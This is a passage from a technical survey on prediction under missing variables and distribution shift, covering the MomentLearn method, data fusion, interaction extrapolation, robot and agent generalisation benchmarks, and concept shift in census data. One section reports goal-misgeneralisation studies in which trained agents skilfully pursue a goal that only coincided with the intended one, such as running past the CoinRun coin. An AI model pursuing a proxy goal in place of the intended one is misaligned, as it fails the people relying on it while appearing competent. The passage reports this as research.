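The problem is easy when the causal diagram is known and, for every variable, some dataset contains it together with all its direct causes. Multiplying the separately estimated conditional distributions then gives the joint distribution. The laboratory example does not meet this condition, because the disease has three direct causes and neither laboratory records all three alongside it.

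### What the shared variable leaves open

Write f_s(x1, x2) for the average of Y that laboratory A finds for a given lifestyle and blood test, and f_t(x2, x3) for the predictor that laboratory B wants. If the three causes are independent, averaging f_s over X1 must give the same number as averaging f_t over X3, for every blood test result:

E[f_s(X1, x2)] = E[f_t(x2, X3)].

This condition rules out very little. Suppose Y = X1 + 2·X3 + noise, where X1 has mean 0, X3 has mean 1 and the blood test has no effect. Both averages must then equal 2. The correct predictor for laboratory B is 2 + 2(x3 − 1), but 2 + c(x3 − 1) averages 2 for every value of c, including 0 and −50. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that for any predictor that satisfies the condition, another also satisfies it and differs from the first by as much as we like.

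Even if laboratory B had diagnoses too, the two laboratories could not always work out how to predict from all three variables. Suppose X1 and X3 are fair coin flips and Y is 1 exactly when they differ. Laboratory A finds that Y is 1 half the time whatever X1 is, and laboratory B finds the same for X3. They would see the same results if Y were a third coin flip, unrelated to the other two.

The obvious fallback is the "marginal" predictor, which averages f_s over X1 and ignores X3. It makes the same prediction for all patients with the same blood test result, even if their genetic data differ.

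### Finding the missing cause in the errors

Guo and colleagues noticed that laboratory A does have some information about X3. The genes affect its patients too, and because nobody there records them, their effect ends up in the prediction errors. If Y changes by b for each unit of X3, and X3 has mean μ, the error on a patient is

Y − f_s(x1, x2) = b(X3 − μ) + ε,

where ε is the remaining noise. Now cube both sides and take the average. The cross terms vanish because X3 − μ and ε are independent and each averages zero, which leaves

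E[(Y − f_s)³] = b³ E[(X3 − μ)³] + E[ε³].

The last term is zero if the noise is symmetric. Laboratory B can measure E[(X3 − μ)³], the third central moment of X3, from its own data. The only unknown is then b.

Suppose X3 in the example has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so most values are small, a few are large, and the third central moment is 2. Laboratory A's errors have a third moment of 2³ × 2 = 16. Dividing this by the third central moment of X3 gives 8, and the cube root of 8 is 2, the correct coefficient. For a patient with X3 = 4, laboratory B can now predict 2 + 2(4 − 1) = 8, whereas the marginal predictor gives 2.

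Squaring the errors would not work. The average squared error is 4 plus the variance of the noise, and laboratory A cannot tell how much of the total is noise. Squaring also removes the sign of b.

In general, b can depend on lifestyle and on the blood test, so the method, MomentLearn, estimates it as a function:

1. Train a neural network f_s on laboratory A's data to predict Y from X1 and X2.
2. Cube its errors, and train a second network h(x1, x2) so that its cube, multiplied by the third central moment of X3, matches them. This network estimates b.
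3. For a new patient in laboratory B, compute f_s(x1, x2) + h(x1, x2)(x3 − μ) for many values of X1 taken from laboratory A, and average the results.

### What the method assumes

If X3 is symmetric around its mean, its third central moment is zero and the method gets no information from the errors. Other statistics of the errors cannot determine the sign of b, because b = 2 and b = −2 then give the errors the same distribution. Even when X3 is skewed, third moments are hard to estimate because a few extreme cases dominate them. In the exponential example with negligible noise, the true third moment is 16, and the standard error of its estimate is about 1.2 with 10,000 patients and about 12 with 100.

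The method makes several other assumptions:

- X1, X2 and X3 are direct causes of Y and are independent of each other.
- The noise is added to Y, does not depend on the causes and is symmetric.
- Y changes smoothly with X3. The answer is exact only if, for fixed X1 and X2, the relationship is a straight line.

The second assumption fails if another unrecorded cause has a skewed distribution. If a fourth cause had the same distribution and coefficient as X3, the third moment would be 32 instead of 16, and the estimate of b would rise from 2 to 2.5.

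The coin and switch example shows how much the method depends on its assumption about noise. Guo and colleagues assume continuous causes, but the algebra also holds here. Suppose a second laboratory records the switch without the label and finds it on in 10% of cases, which gives a third central moment of 0.072. When X is 1, the average of Y in the source is 0.9 and the errors have a third moment of −0.072, so b is −1, meaning that turning the switch on changes Y from 1 to 0. When X is 0, b is 1. Both answers are correct. But the careless clerk's mistakes would produce the same source data with a switch that does nothing, and the method would still give −1 and 1. Only the assumption that the noise is symmetric and does not depend on X rules out this explanation of the data.

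The problem is hard because the causes are independent, so laboratory A's inputs contain no information about X3. If the two laboratories' inputs are related in a known way, as when two instruments measure the same quantity on different scales, laboratory B can convert its readings and apply laboratory A's predictor to them. Guo and colleagues prove that the resulting predictor approaches the best one as the noise in the conversion shrinks. Laboratory B can learn the conversion from a third dataset that contains both sets of inputs, even if that dataset has no labels.

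### Tests of MomentLearn

Almost all the evidence for MomentLearn is synthetic. Guo and colleagues drew the three causes from gamma distributions, which are skewed, and generated Y from randomly chosen functions with a little symmetric noise. They gave the method 10,000 source examples and compared it with the marginal predictor, a "mean-imputed" predictor that replaces the unrecorded X1 with its average, and an oracle trained on plentiful target data that included Y. The table gives the mean squared error in the target. Within each half, every row adds terms to the function in the row above.

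| How Y depends on the causes | Oracle | MomentLearn | Mean-imputed | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| + products of pairs | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| + squares | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Random function of X1 and X2, plus a multiple of X3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| + random function times X3 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| + random function times X3² | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1.31 | 1.46 |

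MomentLearn came close to the oracle in the cases where the theory predicts it should. In the third and last rows, where the effect of X3 is nonlinear, it was somewhat less accurate but still beat the other two predictors. Each row is an average over only five random functions, and the results varied a lot from one function to another.

With skewed noise, MomentLearn lost most of its advantage. For the weighted sum, its error was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the mean-imputed predictor and 0.93 for the marginal one. For the function in the fourth row, the marginal predictor had a lower error than MomentLearn (0.65 versus 0.82).

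Guo and colleagues also found that a predictor trained only on complete target cases, with X2, X3 and Y all recorded, overtook MomentLearn at about 100 cases. They had chosen functions in which X3 had a large coefficient, which makes its effect on the errors easier to detect. Where diagnosing 100 of laboratory B's patients is feasible, training on those cases is safer because it requires none of the assumptions about noise and skewness.

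The only test on real data used a table of 1970s cars. The source data included the number of cylinders, acceleration and fuel economy, and the target data included acceleration and weight. MomentLearn's error was 1.09, compared with 1.46 for the marginal predictor. But the researchers had enlarged the table to 232 rows by repeating cars, which adds no information. The causes were also not independent, because cars with more cylinders tend to be heavier. Guo and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, not a robust method for practical problems.

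### Merging datasets

Statisticians have long dealt with the same layout, under the names statistical matching and data fusion. One file contains shared variables X and an outcome Y, the other contains X and an extra variable Z, and no person can be traced from one file to the other. Statisticians usually assume that Y and Z are independent given X. Koo, Lim and Sohn (2026), in *Statistical Matching via Schrödinger Bridge beyond Conditional Independence*, point out that this assumption defeats the purpose of importing Z for prediction, because it implies that Z adds nothing once X is known (P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | X)).

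Without an assumption of this kind, the two files determine only a range of possible answers. Suppose that among people with a certain blood test result, laboratory A finds that 30% are ill and laboratory B finds that 40% carry a gene variant. The share who are ill carriers could be anything from 0% to 30%, so a carrier's risk of illness could be anything from 0% to 75%. If only 2% were ill, that risk could not exceed 5%. *Partially Linear Models under Data Combination* (2022) derives bounds for a family of regression models in this situation, and its application shows that the bounds can be narrow enough to be informative. *Semiparametric Inference for Partially Identifiable Data Fusion Estimands via Double Machine Learning* (2025) also estimates bounds, but its method still needs the assumption that people with the same X are alike in both files.

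Koo and colleagues look for a single joint distribution of X, Y and Z. They start from the one in which Y and Z are independent given X, then shift probability towards pairs of Y and Z that seem compatible, while keeping the distributions in both files unchanged. In their standard version, a value of Y and a value of Z are compatible if they tend to occur with similar values of X. A tuning parameter sets how strongly to link them, and the researchers choose it using 50 cases in which X, Y and Z were recorded together.

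In simulations with normally distributed data, the method worked well when Y and Z were strongly related. At a covariance of 0.9, a predictor using X alone explained 26% of the variation in Y. The method raised this to 72%, compared with 73% for complete data. At a covariance of 0.3, Z had almost nothing to add, and the method reduced the share explained from 26% to 21%. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the method closed 77% of the gap between using X alone and having complete data. These comparisons omit a predictor trained only on the 50 complete cases. On the normally distributed data, an ordinary regression on those cases should do about as well as the method.

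More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Niimi (2026), in *Cross-Block Conditioning in Deep Boltzmann Machines for Statistical Data Fusion*, notes that each extra row goes into one file or the other and never contains both Y and Z. Niimi linked the variables through the shared hidden units of a neural network, so that a person's known outcomes could help predict the unrecorded ones. Using the known outcomes raised accuracy by 0.19 percentage points on shopping data and 0.36 on census data. Accuracy rose in all 40 combinations of sample size and number of shared variables, and the gains did not shrink as the samples grew. Most of the other methods that could use the same information lost accuracy when they did, and an analyst with only the two files cannot tell whether using it will help or hurt.

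Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they combine cohort studies. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) develops ways to learn a causal diagram from several cohorts when some variables never appear in the same cohort. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) describes an application to rehabilitation patients. Two cohorts, of 94 and 48 patients, had the same 65 variables, but only nine of these matched variables in a comparison cohort, so the researchers merged causal diagrams instead of pooling patient records.

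A variable's name can also provide outside knowledge, much as a description does for a new class. *LBC* (2024) uses a language model to classify table rows that include columns absent from training. The researchers tested it on public datasets by deleting half the columns from the training data only. These datasets are popular, so the language model's pretraining data may have included them.

### Combinations that never occurred in training

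A related problem arises when the source contains every variable but not the combinations that matter. A biologist may have switched off each of 100 genes separately and want to know what happens when two are off together. There are 4,950 pairs, too many to test routinely.

Von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, assume that each intervention shifts a set of hidden variables by a fixed amount and that these shifts add up. The effects on the measurements need not be additive. For example, if a measurement is the exponential of a hidden variable, and one intervention doubles the measurement while another triples it, the two together multiply it by six.

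The researchers prove that data on a sufficiently varied set of interventions determine the hidden variables, up to a rotation, and the shifts. The proof assumes that the hidden variables are normally distributed and that the measurements determine them. The effect of a new intervention then follows if that intervention is a weighted sum of interventions in the training data. For example, data from untreated cells and from separate tests of genes A and B are enough to predict the effect of A and B together. They are not enough to predict the effect of gene C, even if C causes the same shift as A and B combined, because nothing in the training data connects C to that shift. A list of numbers describing each gene can supply the connection if the shifts depend linearly on those numbers.

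Von Kügelgen and colleagues' method encodes cells into estimated hidden variables, adds the shift for the new combination and decodes the result. On simulated data that met the assumptions, it still made errors when the shift moved the hidden variables outside the decoder's training range. On measurements of about 88,600 leukaemia cells, covering 131 pairs of activated genes, it beat earlier deep-learning methods but only matched a linear regression. They leave open how to model interactions, such as when two interventions have no effect separately but kill the cell together.

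Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, 2026) show that experiments that vary one factor at a time can contain information about interactions. Like Guo and colleagues, they use the variation around the average. Suppose that raising either of two factors from 0 to 1 doubles the average outcome from 1 to 2. Raising both then gives an average of 3 if the effects add and 4 if they multiply. The averages from the separate experiments fit both answers, but the spread of outcomes can differ. When one factor rises, the spread doubles if the random variation is multiplied too, and stays the same if the effects add and the random variation is separate.

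Their method, DExtrI, fits the whole distribution of outcomes with the model

Y = Σ f_j(X_j) + Σ g_k(β_k · X + h_k(ε)).

The first sum contains the separate effects. In the second, each curved function g_k applies to a weighted sum of the factors that also includes the noise ε. The noise pushes the argument of g_k beyond the values that any single factor produces, so the function's shape can be learned over a wider range from the outcomes of one-factor experiments. The interaction part must always rise, or always fall, as ε increases, so that each quantile of the outcomes corresponds to one value of the noise.

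Šola and colleagues prove that, under further conditions on the functions, one-factor experiments determine the outcome distribution for every combination within the ranges tested. The conditions exclude polynomials for g_k, so the proof does not cover an interaction as simple as (X1 + X2)². The researchers' neural networks do not enforce all the conditions. The guarantee would also fail if the spread grew for some other reason, such as a measuring device that is less precise at high values.

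The researchers trained DExtrI on the effects of single cancer drugs and tested it on combinations. The table gives the mean squared error divided by the variance of the training outcomes.

| Drug screen | DExtrI | Additive neural network | Ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil (38 drugs) | 1.05 | 1.68 | 2.52 |
| ALMANAC (101 drugs) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

DExtrI was clearly best on the first screen, but a model with no interactions beat it on the second, much larger one. The errors were large on both screens.

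DExtrI did better at predicting how the settings of a neural network affect its error rate. Trained on 39 runs that varied one of five settings at a time, it had the lowest prediction error for joint changes in seven of eight tasks, though its lead was very small in two of the seven. Šola and colleagues also tested it on six datasets of ordinary observations, such as bicycle rentals and house prices, training only on cases in which at most one variable was far from its usual value. It had the lowest average error in all 18 comparisons.

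These tests keep the experimental conditions the same and change only the combination. *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026) reports results for a model of single-gene interventions that had passed a test on held-back data from its own screen. When researchers applied the model without adjustment to two screens from other experiments, the rank correlations between its predictions and the measured effects were −0.14 and −0.27, so genes that it ranked higher tended to have smaller measured values.

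## Controlled experiments that change appearance and underlying conditions separately

Gene screens from different laboratories differ in many ways at once, so when a model trained on one fails on another, it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure. In a simulator, researchers can change one feature and hold everything else fixed. For example, they can repaint a virtual kitchen without moving anything in it, or make a cup ten times heavier without changing how it looks.

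Most of these experiments use agents, which are systems that choose a series of actions instead of a single label. Some learn by imitating demonstrations, and others by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define a change of appearance formally. The world is in some state s. An action a leads to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a) and earns a reward R(s, a). The agent does not see s itself, only an observation drawn from Ω(o | s). A change of appearance replaces Ω and leaves T and R as they were. If J is the agent's average total reward, the cost of the change is

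|J(Ω_train) − J(Ω_test)|,

and an agent generalises visually if this gap is close to zero. Underlying changes alter the other parts of the model.

| What changes | Example | Can the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Observation function Ω | new lighting or wallpaper | yes |
| Starting state | a bowl stands in a different place | yes |
| Reward R | the task is to fetch a different object | only if someone tells the agent |
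| Transitions T | a weakened motor or a heavier load | no, except through the motion that follows |

A change in Ω can change the best response to an image even though the best action in each state stays the same. For example, turning the camera moves every object in the image, so an agent that has tied its movements to positions in the image will reach for the wrong place. Changes in appearance can therefore be as damaging as changes in underlying conditions.

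### Tolerance to new scenery

Zelezetsky and colleagues trained an agent on a simple platform game, then changed the background, added figures that resembled the agent, or changed the agent's own texture. In the new scenery, the outputs of the agent's encoder shifted mostly along directions in which they had already varied during training. The ten main directions accounted for 85% to 96% of the shift in the average output.

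The researchers therefore added random noise along those main directions during training, in proportion to how much the numbers naturally vary in each, so that the part of the network that picks actions would learn to handle it. The agent's peak reward was up to 20% higher than with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Equal noise in every direction made the agent worse than no noise at all. The method also beat PPO on all five games tested from Procgen, a collection with randomly generated levels, although another method was clearly better on one of them. Inverting all the colours, or making all three changes at once, moved the numbers in new directions, and the advantage shrank.

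*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that plan by predicting the results of their actions several steps ahead. If such an agent misreads an image, the error grows with each predicted step. During training, the researchers overlaid other pictures on half of the images and penalised the agent when its predictions differed from those it made from the cleaner versions. They tested it on seven kinds of visual change that it had never encountered. On six movement tasks, its average score was 778, compared with 752 for the next best method and 599 for the same planner without this addition. On four tasks with a robot arm, the corresponding scores were 132, 92 and 40.

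### The coin that moved

In 2022, two groups did the opposite experiment, changing the underlying conditions but keeping the appearance the same. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns its reward by touching a gold coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin, which was in plain view, and continued to the end of the level.

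In every training level, touching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, so the training data gave no reason to prefer one goal to the other. The data in the coin-flip example likewise gave no reason to prefer the hidden switch to the careless clerk. Langosco and colleagues used the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something that only coincided with the intended goal during training. Placing the coin randomly in a few per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

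*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. Its success therefore depended on whether the partner knew the order, which was hard to see. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and lost points. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it could no longer use those skills and got stuck.

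### Robots that repeat a learned path

Researchers have since found the same pattern in much larger systems called vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The usual test for these models is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations in almost the same layout, and the test scenes differ from them only slightly. Recent models succeed on it more than 90% of the time.

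In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven features of these tasks separately and tested ten models. Several newer models have since been tested the same way, including MCF-Proto (introduced in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, 2026), ABot-M0 (evaluated in *RoboSeed*, 2026) and the model in *ΔWAM* (2026). According to *DIVA* (2026), the official protocol allows training only on the standard demonstrations, not on any of the altered scenes. The figures are percentages of successful attempts.

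| What changed | Ten models tested in 2025, average | MCF-Proto | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 61 | 98 | 95 | 87 |
| Background | 68 | 93 | 94 | – |
| Image noise | 51 | 84 | 90 | – |
| Wording of the instruction | 65 | 80 | 84 | 91 |
| Object layout | 61 | 82 | 79 | 58 |
| Camera position | 28 | 70 | 66 | 61 |
| Robot's starting pose | 31 | 66 | 61 | 96 |

The ten older models averaged 91% on the unaltered tasks. Newer models handle changes in lighting and background well, but all three in the table have trouble when the camera moves, which is also a change of appearance. In an extreme case, the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost 1.6 points with new lighting, 1.1 with a new background, and 79 with a moved camera. The order of difficulty also varies, since ΔWAM handled new starting poses better than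 new lighting. *RoboSeed* also cautions that the changes in one category may be larger or harder than those in another.

All of these variables are observable, since the camera shows where the objects are and sensors report the arm's position. The models fail because these variables hardly changed during training. If the bowl is always in the same place, a rule that looks for the bowl and a rule that repeats a memorised movement succeed equally often, so nothing in the training data favours the first.

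Further tests by Fei and colleagues support this explanation. For five of the models, adding distracting objects to the scene reduced success only slightly, but moving the target object reduced it sharply. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. The models therefore seemed to tolerate reworded instructions partly because they ignored the instructions.

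*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behavior on a separate benchmark. A robot told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing reached for the usual place even after the researchers removed the bottle, and it made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. The table gives success rates on this benchmark, averaged over its four groups of tasks, for two widely used models and a newer one. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports all three rates, taking those for the older two models from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

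| What changed | OpenVLA | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look of the objects | 93% | 96% | 72% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 53% | 86% |
| Objects swap places | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| Different task | 0% | 1% | 52% |

The last row needs a correction. Singh and Kanjilal found that common versions of the testing software read the instruction from the task file's name, which stays the same when the task changes. A robot may therefore receive the old instruction but be scored on the new task. The goal is then a hidden variable, and a robot that follows its instruction perfectly will fail. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which leaderboard entries this affects. They cite an independent re-evaluation in which π0.5 received the correct instruction and succeeded 26% of the time instead of 1%, so it did respond to the new instruction, but not reliably.

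RageVLA shows how much the choice of training data matters. Singh and Kanjilal, who work at the company that developed it, generated about 130,000 new demonstrations by moving and rotating the objects, transferring tasks to other rooms and tables, and rewording the instructions. They also gave the model a list of object positions. To test whether the model used this list, they shuffled the positions in it and left the camera images unchanged. Success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the model was using the positions rather than repeating a stored movement.

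Singh and Kanjilal had not varied the colours or textures of objects, and this was the one change in the table that RageVLA handled much worse than the older models. The results come from a single training run, and they did not test the new data and the position list separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

Success also depended on how far an object had moved. The unmodified π0.5 succeeded in all 200 attempts with the objects in their usual places. Its success rate fell to 91% when the target was 7 cm away from its usual place, 60% at 14 cm, 40% at 21 cm, 11% at 28 cm and zero at 35 cm. RageVLA still succeeded in 87% of attempts at 28 cm.

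### Street maps with detours

A model can also predict well without having learned the structure that produced its data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a starting point and a destination, each model wrote a list of turns. A model trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99% of the time, usually the shortest one.

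The researchers then introduced detours. At each step, with a small probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one and let the model continue. The streets stayed the same, and the model's input included the replacement turn. With detours at 1% of steps, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% of steps it fell to 8%.

A different test helps explain the drop. If two routes lead to the same junction and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be available from both. The model met this condition only about 10% of the time, so it wasn't treating the junction as a single place. Its next turn was still legal almost 100% of the time, so it would have scored nearly perfectly on a standard test.

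A model trained on random journeys did much better, still producing valid routes 97% of the time when half of the turns were detours. Random journeys pass through many places that lie on no sensible route, so this model was trained to continue from them. It was also a larger network trained on far more data, so the variety of journeys may not fully explain its better results.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

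Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did a similar test with planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its outputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search returned a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. When they gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law.

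This experiment changed only the question and kept the physics the same, so it doesn't directly test what happens when the physics changes. But it shows that near-perfect predictions are weak evidence that a model has learned the underlying law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that transformers can avoid this failure. They gave the model positions as continuous numbers instead of sorting them into thousands of bins, trained it on slightly noisy inputs, and limited its input to the two most recent positions. They could then read the force from the network's internal activity almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. When the model received 100 positions, the R² for the force was about 0.9, and its activity encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse instead. The version that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions, so choosing the model by test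 score would have meant rejecting the one that had learned the force.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a model that computes forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Such a model might not cope better when the change is in a hidden parameter. The sun's pull had the same strength in all their simulated orbits, and a model given only two successive positions of a planet could not detect that the sun had become heavier. Two positions give the planet's location and velocity, but it takes at least three to measure its acceleration and so work out the strength of the pull.

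### Inferring a hidden parameter from recent motion

The main remedy for agents that face hidden physical changes uses the same idea. A record of recent commands and the resulting movements shows that a motor has weakened, while a single image does not. The agent produces this record as it moves, and the record serves as a proxy for the hidden variable.

An early and influential version is rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced for four-legged robots in *RMA*. It has three stages:

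1. In a simulator, researchers train a walking controller under many combinations of friction, load and motor strength. The controller receives a short numerical code that summarises the current combination.
2. They train a second network to estimate that code from the robot's recent movements and commands. The simulator supplies the correct answers.
3. On the real robot, nobody knows the true code, so the controller uses the second network's estimate and updates it as the robot walks.

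Both networks are limited because they learn only from the range of conditions in the simulator. If the training loads went up to 5 kg, the estimate at 15 kg may be wrong, and the controller may be unable to use even a good estimate. The code also doesn't represent kinds of change that the designers left out.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAda*, try to avoid this dependence. They start from a pretrained model that controls a robot arm and assume that its planned movements are still right, so that only the commands need correcting. Their method works as follows, taking a planned movement of 2 cm to the right as an example:

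1. The robot sends the usual command for 2 cm, but a weakened arm moves only 1 cm.
2. A network trained on the unchanged robot looks at the movement and estimates which command would have produced it there. The answer is the command for 1 cm. Together with the command actually sent, this gives one labelled example of how the arm now responds.
3. For each direction of movement, the method fits three explanations to these examples. One is that nothing has changed. Another is that the arm multiplies every command by some number and adds a constant. The last is that the response depends on the situation, such as whether the arm is holding something.
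4. Before refitting, the method checks how well each explanation predicted the newest examples, and gives more weight to those that did well. Older evidence gradually counts for less.
5. The next command is the one with the smallest expected squared error, averaged over the weighted explanations.

The last step makes the correction cautious. If "nothing has changed" and "the arm moves half as far" each have a weight of one half, the best command x minimises

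½(x − 2)² + ½(x/2 − 2)²,

which gives x = 2.4 cm. As the evidence for the weakened arm accumulates, x approaches 4 cm. In the experiments, the estimated strength of the arm reached its true value within four to six rounds.

Zhang and colleagues tested five pretrained models on LIBERO tasks under eleven hidden physical changes. On average, the models succeeded in 27.8% of attempts without correction and 62.9% with it. The researchers also made objects 100 times heavier than they looked. In this test, correction raised the success rate of one model, Cosmos Policy, from 58% to 76.5%.

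The researchers also compared RoboAda with seven other ways of adapting Cosmos Policy during use. Average success across all the changes was 33% without adaptation, 45% with a method in the style of rapid motor adaptation, 52% with the best of the seven, and 70% with RoboAda. Each of the seven also lowered success by more than 5 points when nothing about the robot had changed, because it responded to random variation as if it were a real change.

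RoboAda works best when the change is systematic. It raised Cosmos Policy's success rate from 73% to 93% under steady distortions of the commands, but only from 59% to 63% when the distortion was random noise, which past movements don't help predict. Under sudden pushes, it raised the success rate of another model, π0, from 28.5% to 34.8%, while retraining that model for robustness had achieved 40.8%. All these tests were in simulation. The method can't help when the plan itself is wrong, as when a robot reaches for the place where a bowl used to be.

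### When there is no time to learn

Past movements reveal a hidden property only if that property affected them. A robot learns nothing about a box's weight until it lifts the box, and a robot that has to throw an object may get only one attempt.

*PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a throwing benchmark in which objects that look identical differ in mass by a factor of up to four, and also in friction and balance. The researchers trained three vision-language-action models on successful throws that covered this whole range, then tested them on the same kinds of variation. The overall success rates were 0.9%, 0.2% and 2.4%, with the highest from the model that used a wrist force sensor.

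Training across many values of a hidden parameter was not enough, because the agent also had to work out which value it was facing. When the researchers gave the models the true physical properties of each object, success roughly doubled on the easiest task, throwing an evenly weighted object at a fixed target.

Hidden physics explains only part of the failure. The models grasped the object in about 21% of attempts, so most attempts failed before the throw. About 6% of the attempts that reached the throw succeeded. The benchmark also varied the lighting, camera angles and kitchens. When the researchers reduced the variety to its minimum, the force-sensing model's success on throws at a fixed target rose from 3% to 35%.

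### From causes to frequencies

These experiments can establish causes because a simulator can hold everything else fixed. When π0.5 fails after an object has moved 28 cm and nothing else has changed, the move caused the failure. But the researchers choose the distance, and the average success rate depends heavily on it. π0.5's success rates from the displacement test would imply an average of about 96% if 5% of the objects in a real kitchen were 28 cm out of place and the rest were exactly where they had been in training, but only about 55% if half were out of place.

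The simulator provides the success rate under each condition, including heavier loads, weakened motors and new instructions, but not how often each condition occurs. Those frequencies have to come from data collected where such systems are used.

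## Natural shifts in census, education and health data

The US Census Bureau asks households in every state the same questions, so researchers can train a model on one state's answers and test it on another's. Because nobody chose how the two states differ, such pairs are a better guide than simulations to how often the relation between inputs and labels changes in practice.

In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets. The tasks include predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 and whether a low-income person has public health insurance. For the first version, they trained 22 types of model in 86,000 configurations. A later revision, under a new title, covers 60,000 configurations and concentrates on methods that rebalance the data or train for the worst case. Both versions report that concept shift was the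 most common kind of shift.

### Dividing a loss between two kinds of shift

When a model does worse in another state, the people there may be of a kind that is harder to predict, or the same kind of people may have different outcomes. Separating these explanations is awkward because some inputs occur in only one of the two states, and for those there is nothing to compare. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, describes a way round this, which relies on inputs that are common in both places:

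1. Train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs.
2. Weight each source example by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the probability that it came from the source. Inputs that clearly belong to one place then count for little, and the two weighted sets have the same "shared" mix of inputs.
3. Measure the model's error on the source, the weighted source, the weighted target and the target.

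Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of younger workers and 20% of older ones in the source, and for 15% and 40% in the target. The source has four younger workers for every older one, and the target has the reverse.

| Where the labels come from | Younger / older workers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 80% / 20% | 12% |
| Source, shared mix | 50% / 50% | 15% |
| Target, shared mix | 50% / 50% | 27.5% |
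| Target | 20% / 80% | 35% |

The error rises by 23 points in total. Between the second and third rows, the mix of workers stays the same and only their outcomes change, so the 12.5-point rise between those rows, 54% of the total, is due to concept shift. The other 10.5 points come from the changing mix of workers. In the fair-coin example, the method attributes the entire 60-point loss to concept shift.

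Liu and colleagues found 169 source-target pairs in which a model lost more than 8 points, and they attribute the loss mainly to concept shift in 80% of them. They also report that concept shift explains more than half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. Neither of these two percentages corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 169, so they may come from a slightly different selection. In the invented example, concept shift explains more than half of the loss but no more than 60%.

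These percentages describe shifts that greatly reduced performance, so they are weak evidence of how often an arbitrary move between states changes the relation between inputs and labels. Many of the 169 pairs also share a state or come from the same survey, so they are far from independent. Because the method needs target labels, it can diagnose a loss after the fact but cannot forecast one.

The diagnosis can still suggest a remedy. When a model trained in California predicted incomes in Puerto Rico, the researchers found that outcomes differed most between the two places for people in occupations that depend on language. The model had no data on which languages people spoke, and Namkoong reports that adding it improved the predictions for Puerto Rico. Another model, trained in West Virginia to predict employment, did badly in Maryland because it did not use education as an input.

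Changing the algorithm helped much less. Liu and colleagues tested methods that train models for the worst distribution within some distance of the source, and these did no better than ordinary training. The choice between trees and neural networks mattered more than the choice of distance. Namkoong argues that this is because the mathematical worst case does not resemble any real US state. A model trained for California's worst case had low accuracy even in California.

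### Why photographs behave differently

Concept shift is much less common in image benchmarks than in tabular ones. People label photographs by looking at them, so the picture contains whatever decides the label, and a photograph of a dog gets the same label whichever country it comes from. A row of census data may give a person's age, schooling and occupation, but the income to be predicted also depends on local wages and much else that the survey left out. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same explanation.

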